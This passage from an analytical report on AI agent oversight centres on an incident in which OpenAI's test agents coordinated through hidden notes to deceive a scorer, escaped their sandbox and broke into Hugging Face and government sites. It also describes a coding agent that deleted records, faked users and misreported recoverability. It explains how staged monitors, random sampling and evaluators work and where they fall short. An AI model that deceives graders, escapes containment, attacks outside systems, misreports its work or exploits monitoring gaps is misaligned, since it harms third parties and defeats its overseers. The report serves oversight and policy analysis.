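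These limits affect the totals less than the findings about the agents' motives. The totals come from stored messages that someone can recount, and errors in reading those messages would probably change the totals only slightly. The findings about motives depend on which passages the AI models selected. METR warns that its models tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and may have made the agents seem better coordinated than they were.

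### A widening count

OpenAI's August report mainly concerned one break-in. The number of known incidents began to rise on 16 September, when *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported six more. They were the first the company had published under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI promised to disclose incidents even before it had determined how serious they were. By then it already had dozens on file, according to *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü.

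KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes how outside researchers were also finding cases in which agents had used websites or contacted one another online in ways that OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI confirmed that agents had entered websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Commerce without permission.

Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in early October it had alerted more than 100 organisations. That number covers only notices sent by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). A notice does not necessarily mean a break-in, because OpenAI says it prefers to warn an organisation whenever its agents' activity suggests a security gap, even if the information they reached may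 have been public.

Some of the incidents were months old when the people affected learned of them. In June, agents entered an Australian portal for Medicare statistics, an intrusion the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later announced. The same month, they entered a New South Wales government site and obtained unpublished historical data on bushfires. OpenAI disclosed that case after the Medicare one, and the site was the sixth Australian government site to receive a notice, according to newmoney's *AI agents*, a Greek business report.

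The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, checked its records and found that agents connected to OpenAI had made unauthorised test edits, which readers never saw, and had tried and failed to break into a public note-taking tool. The agents had also sent millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to an outage in May, according to Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026). If the requests did contribute, the agents were disrupting an outside organisation about two months before OpenAI recognised that it had a problem.

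In another case, agents copied 53 images from ChatGPT users to outside hosting sites, where anyone with the direct link could open them. OpenAI had removed identifying details before using the images for training, which is a sensible way to protect privacy in ordinary use. As a result, however, the company could not match the images to accounts and warn the users that their images had been exposed.

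The search covers 50 petabytes, or about 50 million gigabytes. OpenAI is using AI models to go through the records month by month and is spending more than $500,000 a day. Six months at that rate would cost about $90 million. The company has compared the volume to 66 million years of continuous reading. That is correct for plain English text read at about 240 words a minute, but like Haldane's page count, it overstates the difficulty, because a search for misused passwords can skip nearly all of the records. OpenAI still expects the review to take months and to produce more notices.

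California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Infobae reports that the company had made only 27 of these cases public. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than published material and redacted letters. A company spokesman replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said the company would keep sharing information with the state.

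The total of 80 is difficult to interpret. It may include runs that a responder stopped within minutes as well as attacks like the one on Hugging Face, and one loss of control can affect many organisations or none. Calculating how often agents escape also requires knowing how many runs OpenAI checked. The company describes reviewing millions. If it checked four million, 80 cases would be one in 50,000, a low rate per run but still a lot of incidents for a single company.

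In the same week, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, to study its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data and monitoring systems among the things they may see. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

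### What OpenAI could not see and what it did not pass on

All four ways of not seeing contributed, at different times. The trouble started with an unforeseen interaction between three conditions, each known to someone. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, had given many separate runs access to the same service, and had set some tasks that nobody could solve. OpenAI now thinks that the teamwork training carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone, and that some of them had already learned during training to improvise ways of communicating.

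Events in July also moved too quickly for people to step in, which is an example of what Perrow calls tight coupling. Within 13 hours of first running their own commands on a Hugging Face machine, the agents had administrator access to several groups of the company's computers. Weekly or even daily meetings would have been useless after that point.

The failures from May to early July were mostly failures to pass on knowledge. An internal team saw the notes, responders found the message board, and other responders found that agents had seized a service. Nobody with the authority to keep the tests closed seems to have connected the three findings. The case of the English X-ray report was similar, except that the radiologist had at least written down why the finding mattered. OpenAI's responders appear to have recorded and repaired the problem as a security fault, when the more important fact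 was that the agents were cooperating.

Missing records became the main obstacle only later, when OpenAI had to find out who else its agents had affected. The company had kept an enormous amount of data, but much of it was hard to link together. For example, the transcripts METR received did not give the time of each action, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the times in the period available.

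The opacity of the models matters least here, because for much of this period OpenAI could have read its agents' reasoning and did not. Nobody could have predicted a message board from the research model's weights, but the agents wrote out their reasoning in fairly plain language and explicitly said they wanted to deceive the scorer. OpenAI already had software for reading such reasoning and had used it mainly on agents that write the company's code. It now estimates that the monitoring it has since extended to research runs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. KPBS reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important.

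### New behaviour, old negligence or bad luck

OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking others without authorisation. METR's evidence partly supports the idea that the group behaved in a new way. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, which at times made up about a tenth of those on the board. Others volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. METR thinks the agents together reached several intermediate goals that no single agent of similar ability would have reached.

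There are reasons not to make too much of this. The agents often duplicated one another's work, and their attempts to coordinate sometimes broke down in conflict. By 13 July they still had not found the general method they wanted for fooling the scorer. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate. It would be more surprising, and more worrying, if agents trained only to work alone had organised themselves in this way.

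California rejects the talk of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in its complaint, arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters that staff had warned executives and the board about internal security for years, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. For instance, researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security check each time. OpenAI responds that it protects its most sensitive projects with separate systems that have restricted access.

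Many of those warnings concerned employees or outsiders stealing secrets, so they support California's case less directly than they seem to. The complaint also presents only one side's case, which no court has tested. And the agents used some software flaws that nobody had known about, so even a careful operator might have lost control of an agent once. The dates still make the charge of negligence persuasive. Even if OpenAI could not have foreseen the notes in May, it could have foreseen a good deal by 5 July, when it knew that agents in a hacking test had taken over one of its own services.

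OpenAI says an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents produced an "outlier scenario". It says customers' versions of its models have safeguards the test lacked. In preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used its standard instructions and software for customers. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. After the intrusion, it called the incident a "warning shot", according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

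This account explains the agents' motives well. METR reached the same view of the impossible tasks from the transcripts, although OpenAI had asked it to examine that question and it did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. The word "outlier" is harder to accept. If only one agent in 10,000 would ever think of leaving a note for others, 30,000 agents would include three such agents on average, with a 95 per cent chance of at least one. Other agents would then only have to find the note. An operator running that many agents should expect rare behaviour every week, and the incidents that came to light in the autumn suggest that this was happening at OpenAI.

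The spokesman's point about other developers is accurate. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their AI systems broke into places where they should not have been. This could mean that agents of this ability are very hard to contain, even for careful companies, or equally that competing companies all skimped on the same precautions.

The agents' cooperation helps to explain how far the attack went once it began, and OpenAI's account explains why the agents wanted to cheat. Neither explains the 46 days between the first sighting of the notes and the break-in. Negligence seems the best explanation for those, at least until OpenAI shows what its staff did with the information. The most useful evidence would be the record of who decided to restart the tests on 7 July and what the responders had told them.

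## Proposals to give overseers a fuller view

OpenAI has not published a record of who decided to restart its hacking tests on 7 July 2026, or of what that person knew. Since the summer, researchers, companies and legislators have proposed many ways to make such facts easier to find, including fuller records, AI models that monitor other models, outsiders working inside the companies, and laws that require operators to report. Each would increase what Ashby called the overseer's variety, but only as far as the overseer can understand the information and is willing to act on it.

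### Lists of agents

An operator first needs to know which agents it has. An *agent inventory* lists each one with the model it runs on, the systems it can access and the person responsible for it. Few firms seem to keep a good one. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, reports that nearly 80 per cent of organisations using autonomous AI cannot trace in real time what it is doing, and that only 28 per cent can reliably connect an agent's actions to a human sponsor. Such figures are rough because they usually come from firms' own accounts. An inventory goes out of date quickly, because staff can start an agent in minutes and agents can start others.

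An *agent identifier* would make the list useful to outsiders. The agent would send a code with every request to another organisation's website so the website's owner could find the operator, much as a Legal Entity Identifier shows which company signed a contract. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised its own agents were the intruders, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI's agents also left messages for one another on ten more websites, including a teacher's chemistry site and the personal pages of Polish technology workers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. The owners of these sites could have used a code in their records to identify OpenAI as the operator and contact it.

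The weakness is that an agent breaking its rules has no reason to send the code. An operator could attach it automatically at the edge of its own network, but OpenAI's agents reached the internet through routes the company did not know were open.

Huang objects that tracing each action may still miss the harm. In one of his cases, an entrepreneur building a product with a coding agent wrote his main restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records of company executives, invented 4,000 users to cover the damage and told him, wrongly, that he could not recover the data. No single step had triggered a hard stop. Huang argues that people approve a task and software checks separate operations, but nobody approves the whole sequence, which is what causes the damage.

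### Records that can settle a legal question

Most agent systems already produce logs. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, proposes a criterion, *evidentiary adequacy*, for when an overseer can use a log to establish a legally relevant fact.

His main example has two agents in one organisation. Agent A may read confidential files about a deal, and Agent B may send messages to a trading desk, but information from the files must not reach the desk. If the log shows that A read a file at 09:02 and B sent a message at 09:05, B may have drawn on a public news story or on information from the file that A passed along. The log is identical in both cases, but the rule was broken only in the second, so no method of reading the log can always correctly determine whether the rule was broken.

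In Janssen's notation, a record E can settle a question D only if some procedure f gets from E to the true answer in every case the question covers:

f(E) = D

If two cases produce the same E but different answers to D, no such procedure exists. He concludes that the record must also label events by legal category, for example by marking a file as confidential, and show the relation on which the answer depends, such as that a message came from that file. He applies the test to four questions.

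| Question | What a simple log leaves out |
|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the organisation? | Whether the data was protected and the destination was outside |
| Could a person have intervened? | Who had authority to stop the agent, and how long they had |
| Did the information barrier hold? | Whether the message drew on the confidential file |
| Did the agent have valid permission? | Whether anyone had withdrawn or narrowed the permission by then |

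The transcripts OpenAI gave METR lacked the time of each action, so by themselves they could not show how long anyone had to step in. OpenAI also could not tell whose images its agents had exposed, because it had removed the identifying details to protect privacy. Overseers will often want to keep details that privacy engineers want to remove. The Consolidated Audit Trail's customer codes are one compromise between the two.

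Janssen claims only that the two additions are necessary. A record can have both and still be incomplete or false. It also fails to trace information when an agent summarises a document or a person copies something from one screen to another. He has designed an experiment but has not reported results. Three panels of experts would answer the same questions, one using a bare log, one a log with relations, and one a log with relations and legal labels. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations, the criterion would be wrong or trivial.

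Somebody also has to choose the labels beforehand, which is a more serious limit that the experiment would not test. Before May 2026, OpenAI would have had little reason to label notes left by one test run for another. Richer logs therefore help most with the questions that lawyers already know to ask. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but Janssen notes that it does not, on its face, require labels or relations. The Act separately requires that people be able to understand and override such systems. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

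### Why a single audit goes out of date

Even an honest audit could have been wrong within days. An audit that finished on 11 May 2026 would have found no notes between OpenAI's agents, because the agents left the first one on 12 or 13 May. An audit on 6 July would have found a service that engineers had just repaired.

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) explains why operators' limited view is a bigger problem with agents than with older software. A conventional program follows steps that its makers can list in advance, so approving the program also approves its behaviour. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, remembers earlier work and reacts to other agents, so even after approval it can start behaving in ways that nobody examined.

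Repeating the audit helps with slow problems. If a fault is visible for d days and an auditor visits briefly every T days, the chance that a visit coincides with the fault is d/T, where d is less than T. The agents' notes could have been found for about 53 days before the shutdown of 5 July, so quarterly visits would have had roughly a 59 per cent chance of coinciding with that period. The attack on Hugging Face took about two and a half days, so the chance would have been less than 3 per cent. An annual audit is a reasonable way to check who can stop a test, since that changes slowly, but it is close to useless for catching an attack.

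Telukunta and colleagues want companies to meet a condition based on Ashby's law. The variety that human overseers can handle, multiplied by how much their tools extend it, must at least equal the peak variety of the agents' behaviour. As a rough illustration, five people who can each read 40 transcripts a day cover 200. If 30,000 agents each produce one transcript a day, the tools must let the reviewers cover 150 times as many.

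Transcripts are easy to count, but variety means distinct kinds of behaviour, which nobody has listed. The paper's evidence is also thin. Telukunta and colleagues scored 35 public deployments from published material and put all of them in the lowest band of their scale. The industry may deserve that rating, but a regulator cannot use it to tell careful operators from careless ones. The arithmetic does at least show that human readers cannot keep up unaided, and the obvious candidate to help them is another AI model.

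### AI models that watch other models

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI described a monitoring system that it had greatly expanded after the attack. It works in stages so that the more resource-intensive checks run on fewer cases. First, simple detectors scan a model's activations for worrying patterns. Next, an AI reviewer reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If it finds anything suspicious, an investigating model can read the agent's whole history and run code to reconstruct what happened. For sensitive work, a further automated step compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

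The first detectors might miss a new kind of misbehaviour, so OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5 per cent of the activity they pass as safe. If the detectors missed a new behaviour entirely and each agent's activity counted as one item, a single misbehaving agent would have a 5 per cent chance of reaching the reviewer. The chance that at least one would reach the reviewer rises to about 51 per cent with 14 such agents and 90 per cent with 45. Random checks therefore work much better when many agents misbehave than when only one does. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI's most advanced training runs skip the detectors, and all of their activity goes straight to the reviewer.

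OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July through the new system. According to Business Today, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have been ample time to stop them. But OpenAI ran the replay itself, and nobody has published an independent check. The company also already knew what the agents had done when it expanded the system, so the result may not show how well the system would detect an unfamiliar incident. The replay tested only whether an alert would appear, not whether responders would act on it. When a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, they let the test continue.

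Much of the improvement probably came simply from turning on monitors. OpenAI had not run its monitors for misaligned behaviour during the hacking tests. By 18 November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company said it was monitoring models across most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools.

A real case in September is better evidence than the replay, though it is only one case. A model in training reached the outside world through a flaw in the way its network looked up internet addresses. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October.

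METR had a worse experience when it used AI models to read the July transcripts. Its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. The agents' private vocabulary, such as "ResetNexus" and "poisoned", also confused the models, although the researchers had learned to follow it by the end. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked with METR, said the AI analysts often left out key details or were wrong and overconfident.

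ITPro reports that Anthropic found three incidents of its own by having an AI agent search 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a fourth incident, from January. A Claude model taking a hacking test accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but could not because of a fault in the test. It then broke into an outside machine. Anthropic found the transcripts of this incident in August while gathering material to share with METR. The search's miss rate is unknown because nobody knows how many other incidents it missed.

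Adding a second AI monitor may help less than expected. Two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of cases will together miss 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but still 10 per cent if they share the same blind spots. METR's AI analysts were similar to the models they were studying, and monitors built on the same underlying model may well fail together, as CDO tranches did. Operators could measure this by planting known misbehaviour among ordinary transcripts and recording which cases each monitor catches. AI monitoring is fast and has broad coverage, but until outsiders can see results of that kind, a report that it found nothing should offer little reassurance.

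### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and much of the risk depends on the company's own procedures, which outsiders cannot examine if they only have access to the model. Apollo, which studies deception by AI models, therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this proposal because it is one of the organisations that would do the work, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

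In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to *embedded evaluators* of this kind, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access by 15 October. It also says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

METR and Redwood had already tried the arrangement at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, in a pilot separate from their investigation of the attack. Each sent one researcher to examine the monitoring system, and the researchers found gaps. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI said it had fixed everything that affected the safeguards in its products, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The evaluators gave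 OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

The four agreements that OpenAI announced in November were narrower than many researchers had expected from Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on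 grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property.

OpenAI answers that no standards yet exist for this work, that assessors can ask to meet people who are not on the list, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It also has secrets that a rival or a hacker would want. But restricting conversations makes it harder for employees to volunteer awkward facts, which is one of the few remedies when an organisation has failed to pass on what it knows. The restriction would have mattered a great deal in July, because the people who knew about the agents' message board were on-call responders, and an outsider would probably not have thought to put them on a list.

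Redaction can also hide the reasons for an evaluator's conclusions. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, the evaluators could state that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to their conclusions. A later METR report concluded that AI was substantially speeding up Anthropic's research. But according to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public version omitted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Companies should at least let evaluators state how important the missing passages are, since that reveals no secrets and helps readers judge how far to trust the rest.

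Evaluators also depend on companies continuing to work with them. METR wrote in a footnote to its investigation that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. It took no fee from OpenAI, so it is in a better position than the rating agencies, which took fees from the sellers of CDOs. But a company can quietly stop working with an evaluator, which gives the evaluator some reason to soften its criticism.

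### Duties to report and to submit to audit

A law can give overseers a right to information that they would otherwise see only by invitation. The main measures in Europe and the United States had reached different stages by December 2026.

| Measure | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models with systemic risk | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Applied since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
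| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent audits, incident reports, risk assessments | A bill in Congress, under revision |
| White House accord | Independent outside auditors or evaluators | Signed in September 2026, voluntary |

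The EU presumes that a model poses *systemic risk* if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents without undue delay, and the European Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. However, the rules are written for models that companies put on the market. They may not cover the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

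California's law addresses internal use more directly. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. They must report a critical incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But loss of control is a critical incident under the law only if it causes death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face did neither. A second category covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but it has further conditions that could be disputed for years. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI spends in two days on searching its own records.

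A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also offers little protection if the company does not look for incidents. On 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI connected its agents to it. A 72-hour limit like New York's would have started then, or perhaps later, and would not have affected the 46 days between late May, when OpenAI first saw the agents' notes, and the attack. Operators that monitor less will have less to report, so reporting laws need to be accompanied by a duty to monitor.

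Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 to set national rules for advanced AI. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments among the bill's requirements, which increase with the developer's size. OpenAI has supported the bill's provision for independent verification.

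The main dispute has been over state laws. The bill's original text would have prevented states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan released an outline under which stronger state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. Her version would also require audits where AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. The present Congress ends in early January, so unless it acts very quickly, somebody will have to reintroduce the bill. Democrats will then control both chambers and a Republican will still be president, so the prospects of any federal law are uncertain.

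Until then, federal oversight relies mostly on promises, such as those in the White House accord, which nobody can enforce in court. OpenAI presents its November agreements as partly meeting its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro.

Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that private auditors are the wrong remedy for the worst dangers because they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government testing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes his bill, which would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, extendable once by another 30, and the developer could release it if the review wasn't finished in time. This protects companies from delays, but an understaffed agency could let a model through by running out of time.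 Reviews before release would also come too late to prevent anything like the Hugging Face attack.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, points out that outsiders can examine aircraft and nuclear systems even though their makers also have trade secrets. She told The Indian Express that AI companies could allow the same. Aviation shows what such access can achieve, but access can fail when the overseer relies on the operator's account, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

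The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and they tended to push its nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal tail. In the first design, MCAS could tilt the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, and it acted only when two kinds of sensor reading both indicated an extreme manoeuvre. After test flights in 2016 revealed a handling problem at low speeds, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let MCAS act on the reading of a single sensor, which measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air.

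The safety assessment Boeing had given the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still listed 0.6 degrees. The new figure was more than four times as large, and MCAS could act again each time the pilots corrected it. Two uncorrected activations could move the tail about as far as it would go.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Delegation made sense because the agency could not afford to employ enough specialists to check every part of an airliner, and Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best. Safety had also improved over decades of delegation. But the authorised employees still worked for a company that wanted to finish quickly and spare airlines the cost of extra pilot training.

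The US transport department's inspector general later found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who set pilot training did not. The FAA had agreed, based on the older description, to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about the system, though a jury acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

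A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed 132 days later, in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that an unfixed MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its life. It reminded pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

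In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, including changes to them. The same law gave the FAA more control over which Boeing employees could act for it, and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of a MAX in flight, although nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and left out its four bolts, and Boeing had no record of the removal. Investigators criticised both Boeing and the FAA's oversight of it. The accident shows that an overseer can fix one gap in the operator's account and still miss another. It does not show that the new rules failed, because they mainly concerned design and this was a manufacturing fault. The FAA limited production of the MAX, but in September 2025 it again let Boeing issue final safety certificates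 for some of its own aircraft.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because an airliner changes much more slowly than a model in training and regulators have far more experience with it. Both differences make the case more worrying for AI. Boeing's assessment went out of date after a single number changed, and many such changes could easily occur while an evaluator spends four months at an AI company. An agreement with an evaluator should therefore require the company to report important changes and reopen any conclusion they affect. OpenAI's evaluators also need a way to learn about changes from people who were not asked to brief them, just as the FAA's certification engineers needed one.

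### Seeing a failure without the power to stop it

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied a computational biology laboratory whose staff test AI agents on ordinary research tasks. They argue that companies often put a person in charge of an agent without giving that person the means to oversee it. In their account, an overseer needs to know what the system can do, observe what it is doing, control its behaviour and step in in time. A pause button does not help someone who cannot tell when to press it. That person may become what they call a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure that others caused.

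Overseers need both a full view of a system and the power to act on what they see. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, applies this argument to OpenAI. A researcher reading a transcript saw odd behaviour by a model, a security team saw suspicious use of passwords, and an engineer saw a faulty service. Each treated the problem as one for their own field, and repairing the service came to seem a sufficient reason to continue. Singh compares this with the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, before which managers had accepted technical problems as manageable so often that doing so became normal. He wants OpenAI to have a safety team that hears from both researchers and security staff and can refuse to approve a restart. The company would also have to write down its reasons each time it resumed work.

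Tech Policy Press has published a different version of the critique, about governments that use AI. It argues that many harmful results come from systems working exactly as designed, so people who review the results are too late to question the objectives. Facebook's ranking formula fits this description, because having more people check individual posts would not have changed the 30 points it gave a comment.

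The critique can go too far, because detection sometimes creates power. Publicity brings lawsuits and new legislation, and Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it was preparing to let outsiders look. But formal authority can go unused. The FAA had an estimate of 15 further accidents and the legal power to ground the aircraft, yet it waited. In Ashby's terms, its effective variety was smaller than its legal powers suggested. Another report on the sensor might not have changed its decision.

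A safety team at OpenAI could hesitate for the same reason if stopping a test meant delaying a product, so it would need managers who support it even when a stop proves unnecessary. OpenAI says it is clarifying who can stop an evaluation and who can authorise its restart. On 7 July, that clarity would probably have helped more than another alert, because OpenAI's responders had already found the message board and watched the agents take over a service.

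## Proposals to govern without a full view

Some proposals are designed for overseers who will never fully understand the system they oversee. They either limit what the system can do or have overseers act before they understand it. For example, a rule that stopped OpenAI's agents as soon as one reached the internet without permission would have stopped them in late May 2026, when staff first saw this happen, without anyone needing to understand why the agents were doing it. Much of modern regulation is based on the idea that a complicated system needs complicated rules, and people who favour these proposals disagree. The best evidence on that question comes from banking.

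### A simple rule for complicated banks

Regulators want each bank to hold enough *capital*, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before anyone else's does. The *leverage ratio* divides a bank's capital by its total assets. The *risk-weighted ratio* does the same but counts safer assets for less. A bank with $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets has a leverage ratio of 4 per cent, whatever the assets are. If they are business loans with a weight of 100 per cent, its risk-weighted ratio is also 4 per cent. If they are AAA tranches with a weight of 20 per cent, they count as only $20 billion and the ratio is 20 per cent. The lower weight is sensible if AAA tranches are five times safer than business loans, but in 2008 many were not.

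The first international agreement on bank capital, in 1988, ran to 30 pages and had five risk weights, so a banker could work out the ratio with pen and paper. The second, in 2004, ran to 347 pages and let large banks calculate weights with their own models. In *The dog and the frisbee*, a speech to central bankers, Haldane and Madouros (2012) estimated that such a bank's calculations might depend on several million parameters. The data behind them often covered 20 to 30 years for loans and less than five for market prices. A model with so many parameters and so little data tends to fit chance patterns that will not repeat. The dog in the title uses a simpler method, catching a frisbee without any physics by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant.

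They compared how well the two ratios, measured before the crisis, predicted which banks would fail.

| | Large global banks | US insured banks, mostly small |
|---|---|---|
| Banks in the sample | About 100 | About 8,500 |
| Banks that failed | 37 | 442 |
| Leverage ratio | Predicted failure | No clear link |
| Risk-weighted ratio | No clear link | Predicted failure |

Among the large banks, those that failed had leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than those that survived. The result for small banks counts against a general preference for simple rules. To explain it, Haldane and Madouros suggested that small banks' loans may be easier to model, or that the leverage limit American banks already faced may have pushed some of them into riskier assets.

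The standard objection to simple rules is that banks can game them. If every asset counts the same, a bank at its limit earns more by swapping safe assets for risky ones. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less informative once people are rewarded for meeting it. Kwak (2012) describes the opposite view, that simple rules are harder to game. Both can be true, because a simple rule can be exploited in fewer and more obvious ways than a complex one. Haldane and Madouros accepted the danger, and wanted regulators to give the simple leverage ratio equal standing with the risk-weighted capital ratio.

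Later work supports that compromise better than it supports the slogan. *Taking Uncertainty Seriously*, by Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, found that simple methods "can sometimes dominate" complex ones, especially when data are scarce. *The more the merrier?*, by Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021), tested whether simple cut-offs applied to global banks' capital and liquidity figures from 2005 and 2006 would have picked out the banks that later failed. A small set of different measures generally did better than a single one. Sujit Kapadia, who co-wrote that paper, had also worked on the research behind the 2012 speech. All these tests are limited because they mostly concern one crisis. The 37 large banks failed in the same panic, so they provide much less evidence than 37 separate failures would.

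Regulators have tried a version of the compromise. The international rules now include a minimum leverage ratio of 3 per cent, although Haldane and Madouros calculated that the largest banks would have needed more than 7 per cent to be safe in the crisis. The final version of the rules also prevents a bank's own models from reducing its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of what a standard formula gives. Trapanese's *Regulatory complexity uncertainty and systemic risk* describes that version as a step back towards simplicity.

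Both sides' answers are consistent with Ashby's law, which concerns the variety of an overseer's responses, not the length of its rulebook. The dog follows one rule but can run at any speed, so the rule produces a huge variety of responses. A leverage limit works more like the caretaker's insulation, since many different shocks have the same outcome if the bank has enough capital to survive them. Detailed rules can also satisfy the law, but only if the overseer can tell which shock it is facing, and the banks' models failed to do that.

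### Acting before the evidence is complete

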